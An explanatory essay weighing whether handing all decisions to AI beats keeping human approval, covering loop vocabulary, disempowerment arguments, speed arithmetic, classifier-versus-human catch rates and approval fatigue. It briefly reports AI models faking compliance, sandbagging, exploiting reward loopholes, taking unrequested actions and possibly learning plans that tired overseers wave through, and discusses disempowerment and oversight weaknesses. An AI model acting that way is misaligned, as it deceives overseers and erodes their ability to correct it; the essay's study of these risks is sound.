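# Does an Actor That Hands All Its Decisions to AI Gain a Decisive Advantage over Rivals That Keep Human Approval?

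## What does it mean to delegate fully while rivals hold back?

Any organisation that uses AI must decide how much the AI may do without a person's approval. Suppose two freight brokers, equal in staff, cash and customers, rent the same AI model from the same supplier. At both firms the model finds cargo, negotiates with hauliers and drafts contracts. At the first firm it also signs the contracts, pays the invoices and audits its own results, all without human approval. The second firm differs only in that every contract above €10,000 waits in a queue until a manager has read and approved it.

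The first broker practises full delegation, which means it lets AI systems set plans, act and check the results with no human approval at any step. The second broker is a restrained actor, which uses AI of similar quality but keeps human sign-off on some decisions. A human sign-off is a point at which an action waits until a person approves it, such as the manager's click. The same terms apply to a state that lets AI run its cyber defences, or an army that lets AI choose targets, while its rivals keep officers in charge of those choices.

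Such a pair can exist because an agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a decision developers make, whatever the agent is capable of. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would work under five different user roles. The two most autonomous settings resemble the two brokers. An "approver" leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An "observer" can read the activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

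An actor can therefore delegate fully and still keep control over the AI itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. The owners of the first broker have given up their veto over single actions, but they can still rewrite the AI's instructions next quarter or switch it off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as tasks, and places at its far end agents that pursue sub-goals "without explicit checks and permissions". Company law may prevent a firm from going that far. According to legal scholarship cited in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. The article treats whether a firm could compete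 with no human oversight at all as a question of technical feasibility.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses an older vocabulary, best known from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorts robotic weapons by what a person does. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. In the freight business, the manager with the queue is in the loop, and a manager who watches contracts go out on a screen and can cancel them is on the loop. The first broker has no one in or on the loop.

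The middle arrangement is hard to classify because no action waits for sign-off, yet a person can still stop one that is under way. How useful that is depends on whether the person has time to notice. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is on the loop but supervision is very limited. The US Defense Department groups the cases differently, since its term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Its main dividing line is therefore whether an action needs a person's go-ahead, as it is in the definition of sign-off.

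DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Defense Department to drop the loop vocabulary, mainly because whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how one defines the loop. For example, a driver who steers and sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the drones the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a crewed fighter whose pilot "calls plays". DiNapoli finds it tempting to place that pilot on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general would count a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

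He also complains that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. A manager who approves two hundred contracts an hour without reading them still counts as in the loop. Tying sign-off to particular actions solves the first problem, because one can check whether a person approved a given contract or missile launch beforehand, but it doesn't solve the second. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role.

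### An edge, a lasting lead and a decisive advantage

Claims about the benefits of delegation often conflate three outcomes of very different size. The smallest is an edge, which is the ratio of what a fully delegating actor achieves to what an otherwise equal restrained actor achieves in the same time. If the first broker earns €1.2 million in a year and the second €1 million, the edge is 1.2. The ratio can also fall below 1, which means that dropping approval did more harm than good.

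Management scholars call an edge that lasts despite other firms' efforts to copy it a sustained competitive advantage, according to TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories. Jay Barney, the scholar behind that definition, and Martin Reeves argue in BCG Henderson Institute's *Is Your Strategy a Source of Sustained Competitive Advantage?* that the easier an advantage is to imitate, the sooner it disappears. Toyota kept its lead in quality for decades even though it let competitors tour its factories, because they could copy the production line but not the relations between managers, workers and suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML spent more than thirty years building up its skill in chip-making machines, and most observers think rivals would need at least ten to catch up.

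By that test, full delegation alone seems unlikely to produce a lasting lead, because the second broker could delete its approval queue in an afternoon. Any durable advantage would have to come from what the first broker gained in the meantime, such as customers, cash, data, or the know-how to operate safely without approvals. How long that advantage lasts depends on the diffusion lag, the time rivals take to copy what the leader has achieved.

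A decisive advantage is far bigger than either. It is a lead so large that rivals, even together, can no longer stop the leader from getting its way. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from his definition. The definition used here, in terms of rivals, is looser so that it can also describe a firm that controls one market, but for states the two definitions mean nearly the same thing. An EA Forum entry (2020) adds that what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

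Very large advantages can fall short of this bar. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. Its work would then be equivalent to about $10 trillion of ordinary spending, when the world produced roughly $80 trillion a year. Another commenter had argued that such a team would only need to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than outproduce all of it. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with taking theirs.

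Military superiority has similar limits. Mateusz, writing on AI arms races for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes a decisive advantage from being "merely much more powerful", and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was stronger than its opponents in each war but failed to install or keep the government it wanted. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. It is weaker evidence than the wars, as he partly concedes, because nobody would gain much by succeeding there. But the wars' outcomes also depended on the stronger side's aims and how much loss it was willing to bear or inflict.

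### Why the size of the edge matters

Much of the current interest in this question comes from an argument about competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system revolts or schemes. They say economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. Wages take about 60 percent of US output, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, economies and states will no longer depend on people, and people will lose most of their leverage. Losses in one area then speed up losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their money to shape the laws about it.

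People would have to hand their decisions over to AI, and competition is supposed to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage" and perhaps become uncompetitive. They expect much the same of countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation. They write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, where failing to adopt a superior AI system may come to look irresponsible.

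This step needs more than an edge above 1. The disadvantage must be big enough, and last long enough, to ruin restrained actors or make them give in before they find a less drastic way to close the gap. The size required varies widely. A rival's edge of 1.05 could ruin a firm in a commodity trade with margins of 2 percent, while a firm whose customers have signed ten-year contracts might hardly notice it. Kulveit and colleagues don't quantify the disadvantage, and the works they cite for it cover AI in business generally.

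Their case also mixes two comparisons. Some of the advantages they list are advantages of AI over human labour: it works without fatigue, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power. The second broker already has all of these. It lacks only what it loses to its approval queue, which could be a small part of the total advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If that is right, a fully delegating firm will mostly meet rivals that already use AI well, so the comparison that matters is between AI with approval and AI without it.

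The size of the advantage also matters for the remedy. Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, and observe that the more value such a law sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A rule that sacrifices 3 percent of output would therefore be less tempting to evade than one that sacrifices half. They add that such laws work much less well if only some countries adopt them. Their wider argument has critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, expects economic power to be concentrated in fewer human hands rather than lost to humans altogether. But one can doubt the argument's conclusion and still want to know whether full delegation gives an advantage.

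### Two assumptions

The comparison between the brokers assumes that the AI broadly does what its owner intends. Economists study the opposite case as the principal-agent problem, in which someone gives a task to an agent with its own motives, and the agent withholds information or bends the task to suit itself. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that models in controlled tests have faked compliance and deliberately underperformed. They also describe a more ordinary failure, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure its designers reward. For example, a freight AI rewarded for each contract it signs may sign contracts that lose money. Mild failures add to the losses from errors. If the failure is severe, the owner loses the advantage, and a decisive advantage, if one arises, could go to the AI system instead.

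The other assumption is that rivals have comparable AI. Without it, a gap between two actors no longer measures the advantage of delegating, because an actor with better AI may require human approval for many decisions and still stay ahead of one that delegates fully. Forethought's question of whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others is mainly about a lead that comes from having better AI.

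### What the edge depends on

The obvious gain from dropping approval is time, but the time saved matters only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the whole process takes. Suppose a shipment takes ten days from enquiry to delivery, including four hours in the manager's queue. Removing the queue shortens the job by less than 2 percent. But if the brokers are bidding for loads in auctions that close after five minutes, the second broker loses every auction in which a contract has to wait in the queue.

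Full delegation saves time but can let through errors that human approval would have stopped. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or machine, stops. If ten contracts in a thousand would do serious harm and the manager catches six of them, the first broker has to stop those six automatically or bear the harm they cause. It may also lose money to opponents. Exploitability measures how much more an opponent who knows a decision policy can gain against it than against the best possible policy. If hauliers discover that the AI always raises its offer after two refusals, they will all refuse twice. Customers, insurers, regulators or allies may also refuse to deal with an organisation in which no person answers for a decision.

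Some invented numbers show how these effects might combine. Suppose dropping the queue lets the first broker do 50 percent more business, but extra errors, opponents who game the system and partners who walk away each reduce what remains by a tenth. The broker then does 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.09, times the business it would have done with its manager. If each loss is 15 percent, the figure is 0.92, and the broker would have done better to keep its manager. Multiplying averages also hides the important risk that a single error can be large enough to end the firm.

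How long any edge lasts then depends on how quickly rivals copy it, and its size depends on how much the rival holds back, which the rival can change. The second broker could raise its threshold from €10,000 to €100,000, or move to tiered review, where routine actions are approved automatically and people decide only those that are costly, irreversible or unusual. Most contracts would then go out as fast as the first broker's, and the manager would have time to read the rest.

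## How much speed does removing human approval buy?

Removing an approval step saves the time the approval took, and how much that matters depends on how long the other steps take. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Adding processors speeds up the part of a calculation they can share, but the part that must run in sequence takes as long as before and eventually limits the overall speed. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies Amdahl's law to organisations, where the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall pace.

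Suppose that at either freight broker, the staff take nine hours to prepare a large contract and a manager takes one hour to review it. An AI that works ten times faster than the staff prepares it in 0.9 hours, but the manager still needs her hour, so the job takes 1.9 hours instead of 10, which is 5.3 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the job would take an hour, so it could never get more than ten times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

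A broker that delegates fully doesn't face this limit. Let w be the time the AI works on a job, including any checks it makes itself. Let h be the time human approval adds, and e any outside delay that neither broker can shorten. The restrained broker needs w + h + e for each job and the fully delegating one needs w + e, so the edge is:

(w + h + e) / (w + e) = 1 + h / (w + e)

If the AI works ten times faster than people, the edge is 1.9 / 0.9, or about 2.1. At a hundred times faster, preparation takes about five minutes and the edge is about 12. But if hauliers and a customs office need five hours to answer either actor, the edge at the higher speed falls to 6.09 / 5.09, or about 1.2.

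| AI speed compared with people | Outside delay | Time with approval | Time without approval | Gain from AI with approval kept | Edge from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | none | 1.9 h | 0.9 h | 5.3× | 2.1 |
| 100× | none | 1.09 h | 0.09 h | 9.2× | 12.1 |
| 10× | 5 h | 6.9 h | 5.9 h | 2.2× | 1.17 |
| 100× | 5 h | 6.09 h | 5.09 h | 2.5× | 1.20 |

The manager takes an hour in every row, and the edge grows because the AI gets faster. An approval step that takes a small share of the total time today can therefore take a large share later, even if nobody changes it. Outside delay limits this growth. As w shrinks towards zero, the edge approaches 1 + h/e, so with one hour of review and five of outside delay, no AI, however fast, can push it above 1.2. Outside delay also limits the edge for a drug company waiting for trial results or a chip maker waiting for a machine. If the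 manager can read the contract while the customs office is still working on it, her review adds no delay and the edge falls to 1.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, use Amdahl's law to make a stronger claim. They argue that each further step a company hands to AI yields a greater speed-up than the last, so a company that holds back gives up more and more speed. Splitting the manager's hour into two half-hour approvals tests this claim. With the AI at a hundred times human speed and no outside delay, removing the first approval makes the process 1.8 times faster, and removing the second makes it another 6.6 times faster. With five hours of outside delay, the two gains are 1.09 and 1.10. The claim is correct in both cases, but the second gain is much larger than the first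 only when nearly everything else is already fast.

AI research also faces a large delay outside the decision process, because experiments need time on scarce chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Delay and output

The formula covers one job from start to finish, but a firm runs many at once. Suppose an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, prepares a contract in one hour. The contract then waits four hours for approval because the manager reviews contracts in batches, though each takes her only three minutes to read. If the firm has one agent that can handle only one contract at a time, the agent is idle 80 percent of the time, and dropping approval makes it five times as productive.

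But the firm can run five agents. They finish five contracts every five hours, as many as one agent that never waits, and the manager spends fifteen minutes on them. Idle agents use hardly any computing power, so the bill is about the same. Customers still wait four hours longer than at the rival broker, so the firm would lose the five-minute auctions. Adding agents also doesn't help when each job depends on the answer to the previous one.

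It stops working altogether once the manager runs out of time. At three minutes each, she can read twenty contracts an hour. If both brokers have enough computing power to prepare a hundred in that hour, the restrained one sends out twenty and its rival sends out all hundred. The rival again has a fivefold edge, this time in output, and every extra agent increases it. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes programmers reaching this point, where reviewing every command an agent wants to run becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel.

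We can't infer much about lost output from how long agents wait unless we also know whether the people they wait for are busy.

### Waiting time

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session could in principle do five times as much work in the same time. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 80 percent figure as evidence that people have become the bottleneck.

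A fivefold gain is probably far too high. The 80 percent is the idle share of time in interactive sessions, which an employee starts and steers, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. By August such agents were running six hours for every hour that employees worked, so many employees must have had several going at once. An employee with five sessions open who starts a sixth can raise the idle share without getting less work done. Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

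Human input also includes much more than approval. For example, an agent that has finished its task may be waiting for a human to assign the next one. Full delegation would end that wait too, but only by letting the AI choose its next task, so the gain would depend on whether it chooses something worth doing.

The study does give good reason to think that attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and such management work grew from 10 to 22 percent of the total, according to PyTorchKR. Their situation looks like that of the manager with a hundred contracts an hour, except that Anthropic's staff can choose not to read most of what their agents write.

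Removing people doesn't remove all the waiting either. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which agents built eleven features of his phone app in 14.6 hours. A Claude session, acting as manager, approved each agent's plan, had two other AI models review the code, merged the result and started the next feature. The model was working only 26 percent of the time. The remaining time included automated tests, builds of the app, checks in a phone simulator and gaps in which an agent had ended its turn. An infinitely fast model would have finished the night's work only 1.35 times as fast.

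If Blahunka had approved the eleven plans himself, at ten minutes each, the run would have taken less than two hours longer, so skipping approval gave him an edge of about 1.13. But if he had gone to bed, the first plan would have waited until morning and held up the other ten, because the agents built one feature at a time. He then made a few changes to the process that had nothing to do with human approval, and the next run produced twice as many features. This shows how much such changes can help, though one developer's results prove little about other work.

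### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

A more direct measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask the user's permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a second AI model screens each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it ship about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging into a product). The screening model also stopped more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

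If permission prompts were the only difference between the two groups, h / (w + e) would be 0.25, and the prompts would have taken up a fifth of the time spent on each pull request. The waiting figure is much higher, at four-fifths, but it measures something different. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, so their agents are probably waiting mostly for instructions and feedback, and seldom for permission to run a command.

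The 25 percent figure also doesn't measure full delegation. At the software company Adobe and the self-driving firm Nuro, agents in auto mode hand finished pull requests to engineers for review. These companies gave up the small approvals along the way, 97 percent of which users grant anyway, but kept the final review. Dropping that review could add more speed, but it would also remove a different kind of check.

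The reliability of the 25 percent figure depends on who chose auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison. Those users may well have been more experienced. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. If experienced users also adopt auto mode more often and would have shipped more code anyway, part of the 25 percent is due to the users rather than to auto mode.

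The figure may also be too low, because many people outside auto mode had already stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. A comparison with people who answer every prompt might show a larger gap.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that self-selection can badly distort even a randomised experiment. From August 2025 it paid 57 programmers to submit tasks, which it randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time among programmers who had been in METR's previous study and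 4 percent less among new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

It also found that time per task had become hard to measure, because people worked on something else while an agent ran. A test of approval would have the same problem, so a good one would need to assign approval rules to whole teams at random and count useful finished work instead of hours per task.

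### Gains from using AI

People cite multiples much larger than 1.25, but these compare work done with AI to work done with little or no AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote most of that code, and engineers directed and reviewed it. An actor that keeps human approval could therefore get the whole increase. Anthropic adds that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

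In mid-2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what writing eight times as much code implies for "researcher uplift", the factor U such that AI is as useful as making every researcher U times faster at everything. His conclusions are his own, and colleagues at METR disagree with some of them.

He starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model in which output is the product of its inputs, each raised to a power:

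research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes is one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

That is more than Amdahl's law would allow. For a fixed list of tasks, making half the work eight times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster, and no speedup of that half can make the whole more than twice as fast. The Cobb-Douglas figure is higher because researchers can change what they do. When code is quick to write, for example, they might test ten ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. A restrained actor can similarly adapt to slow approval by shifting towards work that needs less of it, and where it can, the edge formula will overstate its disadvantage.

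Kwa's next model drops the assumption about how easily code can stand in for other work. It uses a CES function, in which a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets this directly:

research output = [β (code)^ρ + (1 − β) (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less of their time on coding once it becomes fast. Coding would then have to speed up about 23-fold to explain the eightfold rise in code output, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), researchers spend more of their time on it, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough, and the uplift is 2.91. The two uplifts are close because the effect of σ nearly cancels when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and the observed factor happens to be 8. An eightfold rise also rules out the case with no substitution, in which code output could at most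 have doubled.

In the last model, Kwa separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI presumably speeds up less. He assumes the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up a throwaway script by a factor of 27, it speeds up critical software by a factor of 3. The uplift is then 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90 percent of coding time and 2.66 if it took 30 percent. His central guess is about 2.5.

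These estimates assume that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as an older line. METR's earlier experiment suggests, roughly, that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If so, the last model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code may be nearer 2.5-fold after also discounting code of very low value, which would mean an uplift of only 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas formula. A reader of Kwa's post objected that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. These objections seem strong enough that I would treat an uplift of 2.5 as a plausible upper-middle estimate at most.

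Research at an AI company also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: pace of research = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45. With computing power held constant, a 2.83-fold speed-up in labour makes research as a whole 1.77 times faster.

Later evidence suggests an effect of similar size. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week review inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies'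 models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

OpenAI publishes a different ratio, which compares agent effort with human labour. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, added up over agents working in parallel, for each eight-hour human day. Six hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours that lead to a breakthrough. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

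### From faster work to a larger edge

The gains from using AI still increase the edge, because they shrink w. Suppose a code change once took eight hours to write and one to review. Dropping the review would have given an edge of 1.13. If AI cuts the writing to one hour and the review still takes one, the edge becomes 2. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck at the company as the volume of code grew.

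Limited computing power reduces the speedup for an AI company as a whole. If dropping approvals sped up its researchers' work by 25 percent, research overall would go 1.25^0.55, or about 1.13, times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. The naive fivefold gain from the waiting figure would shrink to a factor of 2.4. The exponents are rough, and neither result accounts for mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

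## When does human approval catch errors?

An approval step is worth its delay only if it prevents enough harm. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the reviewer's catch rate. On average, reviewing an action saves p × c × L, so the check pays when:

p × c × L > cost of delay + cost of wrongly blocked actions

Suppose an AI agent runs commands on a company's servers, and each command has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Without review, the company loses an average of $10 per command. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful commands saves $1.36 of that, and one who catches 89 percent saves $8.90. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and the delay does no other damage, the first reviewer's check costs more than it saves once it takes longer than about 82 seconds per command, and the second's once it takes longer than about nine minutes.

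Wrongly blocked actions can use up the savings even faster. If the weaker reviewer also stops 6 percent of harmless commands, each worth $20 to the company, the company loses about $1.20 per command reviewed. That leaves only 16 cents of the savings, enough to pay for ten seconds of reading.

### People against a classifier

Both catch rates come from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

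The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier, the AI model that screens actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. At 5 percent, a check in the example above would be worth 50 cents. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

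An actor that delegates every decision to AI can still use a classifier to block harmful commands, so it loses only the chance for people to catch what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 harmful commands that the classifier allowed. Adding human approval after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which is worth about 6 cents per command. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

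Careful staff would probably do better than this. The testers had no code or customers to protect, and an engineer who will have to restore a deleted database has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which readers need to know to apply the rule. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attack.

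Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and rates among flagged sessions don't measure how common harm is in ordinary use.

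### What people do scrutinise

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of single permission requests.

A gap this large suggests that people read plans but approve most commands without reading them. Rejection rates don't measure how many errors people catch, though. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, and approving 97 percent of commands would be right if those commands were harmless.

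One likely reason is that plans give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports that paper analyses. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

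People catch far more errors when they understand what they are being asked to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without a software background as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, 34 of the participants had to approve or block every action based on a plain-language description. They blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions and wrongly stopped about 6 percent of the necessary ones, taking around eight seconds per decision.

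The 59.6 percent figure may understate how well reviewers judged, because an unrequested action isn't always harmful. Most reviewers let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Excluding that action, reviewers blocked 68 percent of unrequested actions.

Plain language can't explain the whole difference from Anthropic's 13.6 percent. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, too few to tire most people, and more than a third of the actions warranted refusal. In real work, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one, and people struggle to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Yan's figure is therefore closer to what people can do when fresh and suspicious than to what they would do over a full week of reviewing.

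Approving a plan also lets people catch a mistake before the agent has built anything on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks placed partway through. Among 48 participants, the intermediate checks cut the time to a correct result by 13.54 percent, because people found errors before the agent had added many more steps that would need redoing. Approval can therefore save time overall, but the study addressed agents that often failed at multi-step tasks, and the saving should shrink as agents make fewer mistakes.

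### Fatigue, trust and lost skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." They describe several ways this happens. People who face too many approval prompts stop reading them (approval fatigue). People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). Over longer periods, people who no longer do a task themselves may lose the skill they need to judge it.

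*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Such approval is easy to mistake for confidence in the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train AI on these approvals, it could learn to write smooth, simplified plans that tired people accept, though they did not observe this happening.

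They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan the user may not have followed. Claude Code users are adapting, but mostly by removing the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of its command-line users had written a rule that approves some or all shell commands in advance.

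The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

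Like these radiologists, an approver sees the AI's answer before forming her own, so she may catch far fewer errors than her skill would suggest. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in practice, since no patient's health depended on the answers and the suggestions were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use. The bias also isn't specific to AI. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

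The evidence for lost skill is weaker. A Polish study looked at 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. As Sánchez notes, the study compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

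Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such drop in a prospective trial in Norway from late 2021 to mid-2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7 percent of examinations before using AI and 30.0 percent after they stopped. The trial can't rule out a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, at least over the months it covered. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at spotting the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an approver needs.

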